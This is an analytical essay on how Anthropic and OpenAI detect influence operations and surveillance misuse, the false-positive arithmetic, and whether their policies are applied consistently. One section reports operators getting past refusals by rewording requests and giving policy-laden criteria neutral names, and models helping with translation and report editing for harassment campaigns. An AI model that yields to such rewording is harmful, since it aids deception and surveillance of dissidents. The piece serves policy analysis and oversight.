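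Investigators now use AI for some of this work. At an OpenAI event, two of the company's investigators, Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang, explained how they use AI agents and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to identify suspicious patterns and search public sources. They emphasized that they look for deception and hidden coordination and do not try to suppress legitimate political debate.

### Signals that honest agencies also produce

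Looking for deception is harder than it sounds, because an honest agency leaves many of the same traces as a dishonest one.

| Signal | Honest explanation | What would suggest deception |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty short comments in everyday language | A union offers its members a choice of wording | The user gives each comment an invented author |
| Several accounts that share instructions | A team has a house style | New accounts take over whenever the provider bans old ones |
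| A VPN | The company requires one for security | The user also asks the model to hide their nationality |
| Requests for text that doesn't sound like AI | Clients dislike prose that reads like a machine's | The text appears under the name of a journalist who doesn't exist |
| Reports on posts and engagement | The agency has to justify its fee | The reports count fake accounts, or accounts lost to platform takedowns |
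| Daily summaries of what critics post | A press office expects questions | The user adds where the critics live |

A provider may only ever see the signal, because the evidence of deception sometimes appears later, on a platform.

A few requests point strongly to deception on their own. The company behind the fake accounts aimed at Malaysia used Claude to build "warm-up" logic, which makes a new account behave like a real person's for a while before anyone uses it in a campaign. An honest agency has no obvious use for that, although a platform might want it to test its defenses. But a classifier usually has to work with weaker evidence.

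### Ten thousand false alarms

Weak evidence is a problem because honest customers greatly outnumber those running influence operations. In an invented example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts that analyze public opinion, and 200 of them serve influence operations. Its detector catches 95% of the 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That makes 190 correct flags and 9,998 wrong ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are correct.

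If the provider closed every flagged account, it would shut out about 53 honest customers for each account it caught running an influence operation. Most of those customers would probably be agencies, campaigners and researchers, because their work looks most like an influence operation.

A better detector would help, but for about two thirds of its flags to be right, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01%, which would leave about 100 false alarms. The detector could then wrongly flag only one honest account in 10,000, even though many honest accounts ask for the same things as the operators.

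Investigators can get more reliable results from the same detector by using a good tip or links to a known operation to choose which accounts to check. Suppose they have confirmed one operation and found 100 other accounts that use its server and paste in its instructions, and that 20 of those accounts belong to it. The detector will catch 19 of the 20 and, on average, wrongly flag fewer than one of the other 80, so about 96% of its flags will be right. The detector is no more accurate than before, but each account it checks now has a one-in-five chance of belonging to the operation instead of one in 5,000.

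Human investigation has drawbacks too. If each of the 10,188 flags took an hour to check, checking them all would take five or six people a year, and an hour may not be enough to find out who an agency's client is. The investigators would also read the conversations of almost ten thousand customers who had done nothing wrong. That intrusion is easier to justify than closing their accounts, but a provider that forbids others to monitor people should limit it.

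Before the 2024 elections, Anthropic said it warned users who broke its rules, suspended them only in extreme cases, and accompanied suspensions with "careful human review to prevent false positives". That review matters more under its current policy, which lets the company act on suspicion alone.

### ChatGPT's refusal and the campaign that followed

A provider can also train its model to refuse harmful requests, which stops some misuse before anyone investigates, but a refusal only withholds the model's help. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and became prime minister that month. The user's proposals included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents, and stirring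 up anger about American tariffs to distract from relations with China.

ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered all six themes in the original plan except Inner Mongolia.

OpenAI looked for the campaign online and found a small number of posts using one of its hashtags, which means "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten each. The user said platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. Those removals probably hurt the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did, since the operators evidently wrote their plan without ChatGPT's help.

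The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations". OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user still had access to ChatGPT after the refusal. If OpenAI had banned the account in mid-October, it would have lost sight of the campaign, but because the account stayed open, ChatGPT went on editing reports for an organization that harassed dissidents. OpenAI eventually banned the account, but it doesn't say whether it had left the account open deliberately.

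The other reports the user brought to ChatGPT described an effort with 300 operators in a single province and more than 100 tactics. They also mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese open-weight models that the teams ran on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't verify all of this, though the reports recorded failures too. According to one update, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

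### Refusals that users talked their way around

Claude's refusals in Anthropic's cases were often narrow. The operator of the radio campaign in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. When Claude pointed out that a scoring system for the station's staff gave weight to politics, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring.

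The Malaysian operation was similar. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused several requests, but the user bargained over milder wording and kept building. Rewording works because a model responds mostly to a request's wording, which the user can change while keeping the same purpose.

Claude also refused some requests and fulfilled others for a China-based user who was trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed units in Syria. It declined several requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. But it drafted the user's messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they arrived, and played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. The user spoke no Arabic, so the translation probably helped the operation more than anything Claude refused would have.

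ChatGPT made a similar distinction in the "Data Center Bandwagon" case. OpenAI reports that the model refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, the dissident known as Teacher Li, but wrote the comments about electricity prices for the same team. An insult is offensive whoever requests it, but a model can't tell whether a complaint about an electricity bill is harmless because it can't check whether the supposed customer exists.

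Requests for software give a model even less evidence of the user's intent, which helped the Iranian units get their surveillance tools. A stricter model would have refused more of those requests, but also many from ordinary programmers who need a browser extension or a database form.

### What Anthropic's tests measured

Simulated conversations are a more systematic check than a collection of cases. In Anthropic's April 2026 tests, Claude mishandled 6% or 10% of the simulated influence operations, depending on the model.

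Those rates still leave a persistent user with good odds. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 46% of the time, or 65% of the time if the chance were 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, because users learn from each refusal, which improves their odds. But Anthropic monitors its deployed models, and ten attempts give it more chances to notice.

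Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to test the models' capabilities, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more powerful model, completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction in practice.

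Those two models were now capable enough that the main obstacle to their running much of a campaign was that they refused. That is worrying for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing.

None of the influence operations in Anthropic's September report used its Mythos models or the related Fable models. Better safeguards may be part of the reason, but most operators also didn't need a stronger model, because a cheap one can easily write fifty tweets about an electricity tariff.

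### How far the operations spread

The table lists fifteen operations that Anthropic and OpenAI exposed in 2026, with their Breakout Scale ratings, and two others that the companies described but did not rate.

| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| One | Kenyan tweets | "Tech and Tariffs" |
| Two | French agency's news sites; Malaysian election platform; exiled Iranian opposition network | "Data Center Bandwagon" |
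| Three | Iranian state propaganda bodies; Bangladeshi fake news; UAE-linked influencer network | Burke Institute (lower end); "Fish Food" (top end) |
| Four | Central African radio | Rudnev campaign and "No Bell" (both at the lower end) |
| Five | None | Russian group in Latin America |
| Six | None | None |
| Not rated | Russian state media | "Cyber Special Operations" |

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI rated the two June campaigns a One and a Two. "Tech and Tariffs" got the One, so "Data Center Bandwagon" presumably got the Two.

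Eleven of the fifteen operations got a Three or lower. One reason is that AI providers sometimes catch an operation while its operators are still building it. Another is that new fake accounts have few followers, so hardly anyone sees what they post. Some operators may not mind having a small audience. OpenAI thought the Rudnev campaign was designed to create the appearance of engagement rather than to achieve it, and a client who pays for 20 posts a day per account can check that the posts were made even if few people read them.

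The choice of cases also affects the ratings, and could raise or lower them. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found, so the average operation may be even smaller. But the reports can't include operations that nobody detected, and the people running those may also have been better at finding an audience.

Ratings have risen since the first reports. In 2024, Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* noted that none of the five operations OpenAI had just exposed scored higher than a Two. The higher ratings in 2026 mostly came from older means of distribution, so they don't show that AI-written propaganda has become more persuasive.

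The Central African operation reached Category Four because a radio station founded and funded by the Wagner Group broadcast the operation's material every day, and local news outlets carried it. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content. In the Russian state media cases, the Claude-written text Anthropic could trace ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that aired. Anthropic didn't rate those cases, which is reasonable, since the scale measures how far content spreads beyond its starting point and a state channel already has an audience.

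Anthropic was less consistent about other broadcasters. The exiled Iranian opposition network had satellite television and shortwave radio but got a Two because it distributed its material through its own outlets. Wagner's radio station was arguably also the operation's own outlet. The local news coverage justifies a higher rating for the African case, but the daily broadcasts alone would not.

The other ratings depended on ordinary editors publishing the campaigns' articles. The Rudnev campaign's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts got single-digit engagement, but OpenAI rated the campaign a Four because some regional news sites in Argentina apparently published its articles. "No Bell" got a Four because African news sites ran articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the byline on 53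 articles but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The photograph used for him also appeared on the old profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

### Six tweets from one prompt

The "Fish Food" case comes closest to separating the effect of AI-written text from the effect of the account that posts it. "Fish Food" is OpenAI's name for a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar ("fisherman"), a pro-Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Their users generated posts for Rybar's own channels, as well as comments that appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar.

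The main user once had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Their views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to more than 150,000, on an account with over 600,000 followers.

OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets. This is the most natural explanation, but six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed. Follower counts also don't explain the whole gap, because the larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one but got at least 2,600 times as many views. A better tweet, luck or X's recommendation system could account for the rest.

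A provider can still use the comparison to judge where its efforts are likely to matter. If Rybar lost access to ChatGPT, it could hire a writer or use another model and still reach the same followers. The network would need longer to replace the account with 600,000 followers if a platform removed it.

OpenAI didn't establish how the tweets got from ChatGPT to the six accounts. The main user also drafted plans to sell influence campaigns in Africa, the largest budgeted at up to $600,000 a year, but OpenAI found no sign of matching activity there.

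### Campaigns with an audience of one

Reach is a poor measure of campaigns that try to silence someone. The "Cyber Special Operations" reports claimed that operators had posted a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian and photos of a gravestone. OpenAI found that such a hoax had circulated in August 2023. It would have been cruel to Jie and his friends even if few other people had seen it.

According to the same reports, operators provoked another dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing with them on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. By late November 2025, X had restricted his account. The account was still active, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction. A campaign like this aims to reduce the number of people who read something, so it would score low on the Breakout Scale even if it worked perfectly, and OpenAI was probably right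 not to rate these operations.

### What the providers have not published

The published cases show that Anthropic and OpenAI can catch influence operations, but not how many they catch or how often they accuse the wrong customer. OpenAI (2025) reported disrupting more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, about two a month. That total includes hackers and scammers as well as influence operations, and a network can be one account or hundreds.

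Anthropic's transparency pages list total banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. These totals cover its whole service, so they don't show how many banned accounts belonged to influence operations or how many social listening firms it banned by mistake. Successful appeals are also a poor substitute for a false-positive rate, because many people who lose an account will sign up with a competitor instead of appealing.

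A provider could fill some of these gaps easily. Its investigators already know how many flags they checked and how many turned out to be wrong, and publishing both numbers wouldn't tell operators how the detector works. Missed operations are much harder to count. In the invented example, the detector misses ten accounts among the 989,812 it doesn't flag. An auditor who examined a random thousand of those would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the ten, so the 95% catch rate would be almost impossible to confirm that way.

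Outsiders can check some of what the providers report. Anthropic lists websites and account names from its cases, so other researchers can look them up. They can't see the prompts, so they have to trust Anthropic about what a user asked for and which accounts had the same operator. The companies also rate the reach of their own cases. OpenAI is unlikely to misunderstand the Breakout Scale, because Nimmo, who devised it, is now the company's principal investigator and wrote its June report.

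Outside checks have already corrected one rating. In 2024 OpenAI put an operation called "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with websites in Britain. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, which OpenAI acknowledged in a 2025 update. The mistake shows the risk of basing a rating on an operation's own account of its success.

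Academic research doesn't make up for the missing data. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 that discussed how generative AI might harm the information environment. Just over a third warned that it would undermine democratic decision-making, but only nine of the 86 claimed to measure any impact.

The largest gap in the record concerns open-weight models. OpenAI learned of the province that experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen only because one official used ChatGPT to polish the reports. OpenAI found it ironic that the operators in its two June cases used an American model to criticize American technology policy, and couldn't tell why they hadn't used a Chinese one. If OpenAI and Anthropic report fewer operations next year, people may have stopped running them or moved to models that no provider can monitor.

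## Whether the line can be applied consistently

Providers can't enforce their rules on operators who run open-weight models on their own machines, but they should give everyone else the same answer to the same request. A provider that bans a Chinese contractor for tracking dissidents but helps an American agency do the same is basing its decision on who the customer is.

The claim that providers apply the line consistently needs four premises:

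1. The rules describe conduct that anyone could commit, whatever their views or nationality.
2. The provider can see enough to tell which conduct is happening.
3. The provider treats like conduct alike, whoever the client is.
4. Providers' rules agree closely enough that the answer doesn't depend on which company a customer chose.

A premise can hold for fake personas and fail for surveillance, so each needs testing on both.

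### Swapping the parties

One way to check whether a rule describes conduct is to swap the people involved. If a solar company in Arizona had used ChatGPT to write the "Data Center Bandwagon" comments, again in the voices of invented neighbors, it would have broken OpenAI's ban on deceit just as the Chinese team did. The Kenyan marketer's tweets would have broken Anthropic's rule on fake personas just as clearly if they had praised the opposition.

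Anthropic's cases pass a similar check. Its September report covers influence operations run by both Iranian state propaganda bodies and a network of exiles who oppose that state. If Anthropic were policing opinions, it would probably have acted against only one side.

Some rules do depend on nationality, though. Anthropic forbids access from countries it doesn't support. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A supermarket chain with such links therefore can't use Claude to count complaints about bread, even though a chain in Chicago can use it for the same task.

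Anthropic can reply that access rules, much like an export ban, limit who may be a customer and are separate from rules on customers' conduct. That is fair, but readers of a threat report need to know which kind a user broke. An operator in an unsupported country can lose an account without deceiving anyone, so a report that mixes the two kinds of violation will make deception look more concentrated in those countries than it is.

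Rules on content are harder to defend as neutral than the rule on fake personas, which can be applied without judging what the personas say. Anthropic forbids users to amplify "conspiratorial narratives" aimed at a particular group, person or entity, and somebody has to decide which narratives those are. The claim that most public comments on internet regulation in 2017 were fake would have sounded conspiratorial before New York's attorney general documented it.

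Broad wording can also hide favoritism. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that two senior Trump administration officials suspected Anthropic of enforcing its policy selectively, based on politics, and of using vague terms that it could interpret as it liked. They had a point about vagueness, since the policy didn't define domestic surveillance in a law enforcement context. But the evidence of political bias is weak, because Anthropic's limits applied to the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration agency ICE alike, the position had long been in effect, and the article gives no example of an agency that got better treatment for its politics.

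### Purposes that nobody types

A provider can often recognize a fake persona from the request itself, because the user has to ask for one. Monitoring is harder to judge because Anthropic's exception for aggregated analysis depends on the purpose of the analysis, which users rarely state.

Suppose a user asks Claude to sort 5,000 posts about immigration raids by attitude and show which neighborhoods are angriest. A newspaper might want this for a story, a legal charity might want to know where to send lawyers, and an enforcement agency might want to choose where to raid next. Anthropic's policy permits the first two and forbids the third, but all three can send identical prompts. A dishonest user has good reason to hide the purpose, and the omission wouldn't stand out because honest users have no reason to explain theirs.

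A rule that depends on purpose works best against users who reveal their purpose. The Iranian users who told Claude where they worked gave Anthropic evidence a more careful unit would have withheld. If two agencies do the same work and only the indiscreet one loses its account, the provider has treated them unequally, even if it never intended to favor either.

A provider could instead rely on features it can see. For example, it might exempt an analysis only if the output contains no account names and every group has at least fifty people. Two reviewers would usually reach the same answer under that rule. But the map of angry neighborhoods would pass, so the provider would gain consistency by giving up some protection.

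A provider could also ask customers about their purpose before they start. Anthropic already runs verification programs in which cybersecurity and life sciences customers apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar program for firms that monitor public opinion could record their clients and purposes once, so that investigators wouldn't have to guess from each prompt. Applicants can lie, but a false application would give the provider a clear reason to ban them. The paperwork would mainly burden small agencies and researchers, who have less time for it.

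Government work is a further problem because much of it is secret. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company can "independently verify" that the department doesn't cross the company's red lines, partly by running its own classifiers. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* accept that the company's visibility "may appropriately be limited" in some highly sensitive settings. These statements are compatible, since a classifier can read prompts that no ordinary employees are allowed to see. But a classifier that detects a request to reconstruct one man's movements can't determine from the prompt whether he is American or whether a court approved the search.

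### Separate terms for governments

Anthropic openly gives some customers different rules. It may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its restrictions to their missions and legal powers, if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. The provision doesn't identify any rule that Anthropic will never relax, and it doesn't require the company to publish the terms.

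Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, from the Claude 3 period, describes an early version of this line. Anthropic relaxed its rules on monitoring people so that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, including identifying covert influence campaigns, but it kept its restrictions on disinformation campaigns and censorship.

The exceptions had limits. Albergotti reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had refused to let federal law enforcement contractors use its models for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Three weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic plans national security expansion* (2025) reported that the company planned to let customers such as the Defense Department conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop, and to let Claude make recommendations about foreign intelligence.

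A defender of separate terms would say that these customers aren't in the same position as a marketing firm. An intelligence agency acts under laws, answers to courts and legislators, and sometimes has to monitor people who will never consent. That is a good reason to allow it work that a marketing firm would not be allowed to do. But governments can also detain the people they find, which is a reason to be stricter with them. Treating like conduct alike still requires considering who the client is, because the client's powers affect how much harm the conduct can do. It is more reasonable to ask that two governments with similar powers and oversight get the same answer.

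### The dispute over "any lawful use"

That demand faced its hardest test in 2026. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, already used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on "mass surveillance of Americans" and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

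Both sides said they opposed mass surveillance of Americans. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying it had no interest in such surveillance, which he called illegal. If he was right, Anthropic's ban did not stop the department from doing anything it wanted to do.

Amodei argued that some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent is legal. He wrote that under current law the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless by itself, but AI can automatically combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and can do this for the whole population. A contract that permits everything lawful would therefore permit much of this surveillance. The two sides disagreed about whether the law already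 covers the danger. Amodei had the better argument on purchased data, because Parnell's answer doesn't address it.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, noted that this wording didn't prevent the use of personal data from brokers. On March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

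The amendment dealt with much of Amodei's example, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* asks what the words "deliberate" and "intentional" leave out. An analyst might search purchased location records from ten million phones for one foreign spy. Most of the phones would belong to Americans the analyst never meant to track, but the model would still process their locations. The amendment doesn't settle whether that counts as deliberate or intentional.

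The department punished Anthropic for refusing. In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, and his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. OpenAI said publicly that Anthropic shouldn't get this label, and that it had asked the department to offer all AI companies the same terms OpenAI had accepted.

Courts have split over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation in August and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that heavily restricted models might shut down and cause military operations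 to fail. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Neither ruling decides whether Anthropic drew its line in the right place, but both show how expensive it can be to hold a government to a rule. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, while a provider loses almost nothing by banning a marketer in Kenya.

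The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeal, objects to letting a company set such rules at all. AFPI's Joel Thayer argues that a supplier can't be embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations", and that accountable officials should decide. This is a serious argument, because Amodei is not an elected official. But the department could hire another supplier, and did within a day. A refusal is closer to a veto when there is no substitute, and officials told Albergotti in 2025 that Claude models were in some cases the only leading models with top secret clearance.

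### People outside the United States

OpenAI's and Anthropic's red lines on surveillance protect people in the United States far better than people elsewhere. OpenAI defines domestic mass surveillance as a government's surveillance of its own population or others within its jurisdiction. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, supports lawful foreign intelligence work and objects only to domestic mass surveillance.

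The Iranian unit that used Claude to list opposition accounts was watching people abroad as well as at home. An American intelligence agency with the right contract could run the same analysis on another country's exiles under either company's approach. The agency would have to follow laws and answer to oversight committees, and it wouldn't necessarily put its targets in a file with a tab labeled "action". But the foreigners these contracts leave exposed can't vote for the legislators who oversee the agency and would struggle to challenge it in court, so the appeal to democratic accountability is weakest for them.

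OpenAI's principles also leave a gap on deception. They rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions and uses of force without proper human judgment, and the evasion of legal limits or oversight, but they don't mention covert influence on foreign populations. The Pentagon has run such a campaign before, using fake accounts in the Philippines. An agency that wanted ChatGPT's help to repeat it would need OpenAI's approval and an exception to the ban on deceit. OpenAI might well refuse, since it says it supports government uses that benefit people. Still, the company could easily have included covert influence in its list.

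### American agencies that watch their critics

US agencies already buy monitoring similar to the work for which providers have banned other governments' contractors. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that ICE asked contractors to watch nine platforms in real time and log criticism every day. ICE then hired Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million.

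A daily log of criticism could be an ordinary file of press clippings, but it looks different when contractors are also allowed to identify the critics. Focal News' *ICE Contractors Authorized to Track Social Media in Real Time* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley and the *Christian Science Monitor*, which found that ICE contractors are allowed to use facial recognition, locate users and build psychological profiles, though they may not have done all of these things.

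ICE has also bought other tools. *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* (Kimery, 2026) describes a contract with Hootsuite, a company better known for its marketing dashboards, that covers AI-powered monitoring, visual recognition and analysis of historical data. According to *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2026), ICE paid $2 million in September 2025 for two Penlink products. One of them, Tangles, can put accounts on a watch list and run sentiment analysis on a target's posts, the same technique the supermarket uses to count complaints about bread.

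The Intercept (2025) reported that three major unions had sued to stop the State Department's "catch and revoke" program, an AI-powered effort to find immigrants with "hostile attitudes" toward the government and revoke their visas or green cards. EFF, a digital rights group that helps represent the unions, says many members changed what they posted or stayed away from rallies, and that one decided not to report a wage theft claim. The unions gathered these accounts to support their lawsuit, so the accounts are better evidence that the program frightened some people than of how many it frightened.

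Amivero, Hootsuite and Penlink hold the ICE contracts, so these cases don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI has bent its rules, but they do show what equal treatment would require if such a vendor asked to use Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic's public policy would forbid a watch list of critics, because such a list tracks people without their consent. The policy is less clear about the decision to revoke a visa, because an agency could describe "catch and revoke" either as a recommendation on immigration status or as a suggestion on whom to investigate or detain. Anthropic forbids the latter but permits the former, as a high-risk use, if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the individual learns that AI was involved.

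OpenAI would have to approve the work first. Its principles exclude retaliation against people "for the lawful exercise of rights", which closely matches how the unions describe the program. The administration would presumably deny retaliating, and OpenAI would then have to judge its own government's motives, as it already does with China's.

### "Democratic AI"

OpenAI explains its surveillance bans partly by the kind of government involved. In October 2025, it defined "democratic AI" as AI shaped by the democratic principles "America has always stood for", and said this included keeping authoritarian regimes from using AI to control their citizens. In a June 2026 announcement, OpenAI dropped America from the definition but warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics".

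A Chinese activist named in a briefing has no independent court to turn to, while an American union can sue, so a provider that ignored this difference would be ignoring part of the harm. But labeling a whole country democratic or authoritarian is a crude way to judge whether a particular agency is accountable. A democracy can run an unaccountable program, and most work in an authoritarian state's health ministry is harmless.

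OpenAI's principles are more careful than its slogan. They give priority to partners who "share our values" but say that being an American ally isn't enough, and that OpenAI won't support a prohibited use whoever the partner is. If the company follows them, a government's regime type affects whether OpenAI considers its request, but the intended use determines whether OpenAI agrees. The principles also leave hard tradeoffs over force and privacy to governments that are accountable and follow the rule of law. Consistent application therefore depends largely on whether OpenAI would ever conclude that an American agency no longer met those conditions.

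### Where the exposed operators come from

If providers favored some countries, the bias might appear in whom they expose. The table counts the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report and nine that OpenAI described the same year. The OpenAI list is incomplete.

| Origin of the operators | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2 | 4 |
| China | 0 | 3 |
| Iran | 1 | 1 |
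| Iranian exiles | 1 | 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | 0 |
| Bangladesh, France, Kenya and Turkey | 1 each | 0 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 1 |

The country assigned to two entries is debatable. "No Bell" is listed under Russia because its user worked for a Russian-speaking manager, though some of the pages involved had administrators in Ukraine. The Rudnev campaign is listed under Pakistan, where its user was, though it served a Russian.

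Russia, China and Iran account for eleven of the eighteen cases, made up of eight of OpenAI's nine but only three of Anthropic's nine. China does appear among Anthropic's surveillance cases, alongside Iran, a consultant in Mali and an Israeli-Singaporean vendor. OpenAI's 2025 cases include a marketing firm in the Philippines and several sets of Chinese accounts.

None of the eighteen operations came from the United States, which has a huge marketing industry and many ChatGPT users. Journalists have found American firms that sell fake online personas, including the makers of Overwatch and Doublespeed. Those firms may use other companies' models, and an American agency that wanted to influence people covertly would probably use a classified contract, which no public threat report would cover. Still, the absence is striking enough to need an explanation.

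Real differences in activity explain some of the pattern. Russia, China and Iran have well-documented state programs for covert influence, so an unbiased count would find many operations there. Access rules lower the count by keeping out some operators in unsupported countries, but they also raise it by making the others conspicuous, because a user who hides behind a VPN attracts attention.

Uneven investigation can also distort comparisons between countries, even if the rule is applied fairly to every account. Suppose two countries each have 20 operations, and investigators examine half of those in the first country but only a tenth of those in the second. They will find ten and two, and a reader will conclude that the first country is responsible for 83% of the problem. The companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI called its October 2025 findings on China a limited snapshot from a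 selection of its bans.

The published cases suggest that Anthropic doesn't simply favor America's friends, since it exposed a French company and officials of the UAE, an American partner. But the cases can't rule out a milder bias toward investigating accounts outside the United States. To test for that, a provider would have to publish how many accounts it investigated in each country and what first drew its attention to them.

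OpenAI's June cases raise a different worry, because the company was one of the targets as well as the investigator and publisher. One of the two campaigns opposed the data centers OpenAI depends on. Accounts connected to the other were probably also behind claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, which OpenAI called entirely false.

OpenAI handled its conflict of interest over data centers reasonably well. It called the argument over them a legitimate debate and didn't exaggerate the campaign's reach. But it presented two campaigns with almost no audience as significant because they attacked "a foundation of US technological leadership". A fair test is whether OpenAI would give the same publicity to an equally feeble campaign in favor of data centers. No such campaign is among the eighteen, perhaps because none existed. A company in this position could give its evidence to outside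 researchers and let them write the assessment.

### How closely Anthropic and OpenAI agree

Even if each company applied its own rules perfectly, customers could get different answers from different companies. The table compares the two companies whose threat reports supply most of the known cases.

| Activity | Anthropic | OpenAI | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking individuals | Forbids it without consent, even for public posts | Protects private or sensitive information and forbids classifying people by behavior | Partial |
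| Fake personas | Has a specific rule | Relies on bans on deceit and impersonation | Close |
| Hidden sponsorship | Has a specific rule for political and commercial messages | Relies on its ban on deceit | Close in clear cases, uncertain in others |
| Political campaigning | Allows it if honest | Forbids campaign messages at scale, even if honest | None for mass messaging |
| Government exceptions | Negotiates terms with certain governments | Grants approved partners case-by-case exceptions | Similar procedure, different contracts |

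OpenAI and Anthropic agree most on the clearest deceptions. Both would reject the second supermarket's invented customers. But if a mayor's campaign wanted to send honest letters to pensioners, Anthropic would allow it and OpenAI wouldn't. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reaffirms the ban on scaled messaging. The companies disagree because OpenAI worries about the volume of political messages and Anthropic about their honesty, and a reasonable person could choose either.

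Two companies are too few to represent an industry that also includes Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Mistral. The available evidence on government work suggests wider disagreement. Albergotti found that other providers often had exceptions for law enforcement, and beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* says that AI companies other than Anthropic have mostly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

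Disagreement between providers matters most when a rejected client can go to another one. If seven providers each had an 80% chance of rejecting a borderline client and decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept would be 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%. The most permissive provider then sets the rule in practice, and refusals by stricter ones mainly affect who gets the business. Sharing tips helps only where the rules overlap. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan marketer was useful because both companies forbid fake citizens, but a tip about an honest campaign's mass emails would give Anthropic no reason to act.

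### Making judgments more uniform

Providers could start by agreeing on how large a group must be before an analysis counts as aggregated, and whether following someone's public posts counts as tracking. They could share these definitions without adopting identical policies, so OpenAI could go on banning campaigns that Anthropic allows. The officials who complained to Albergotti about vague terms would presumably welcome clearer ones, although they would also want narrower ones. The Department of War has said it will convene a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own staff to discuss privacy and other issues. The group could agree on definitions quickly, but it would include only the buyer and the sellers, with nobody to represent the people under surveillance.

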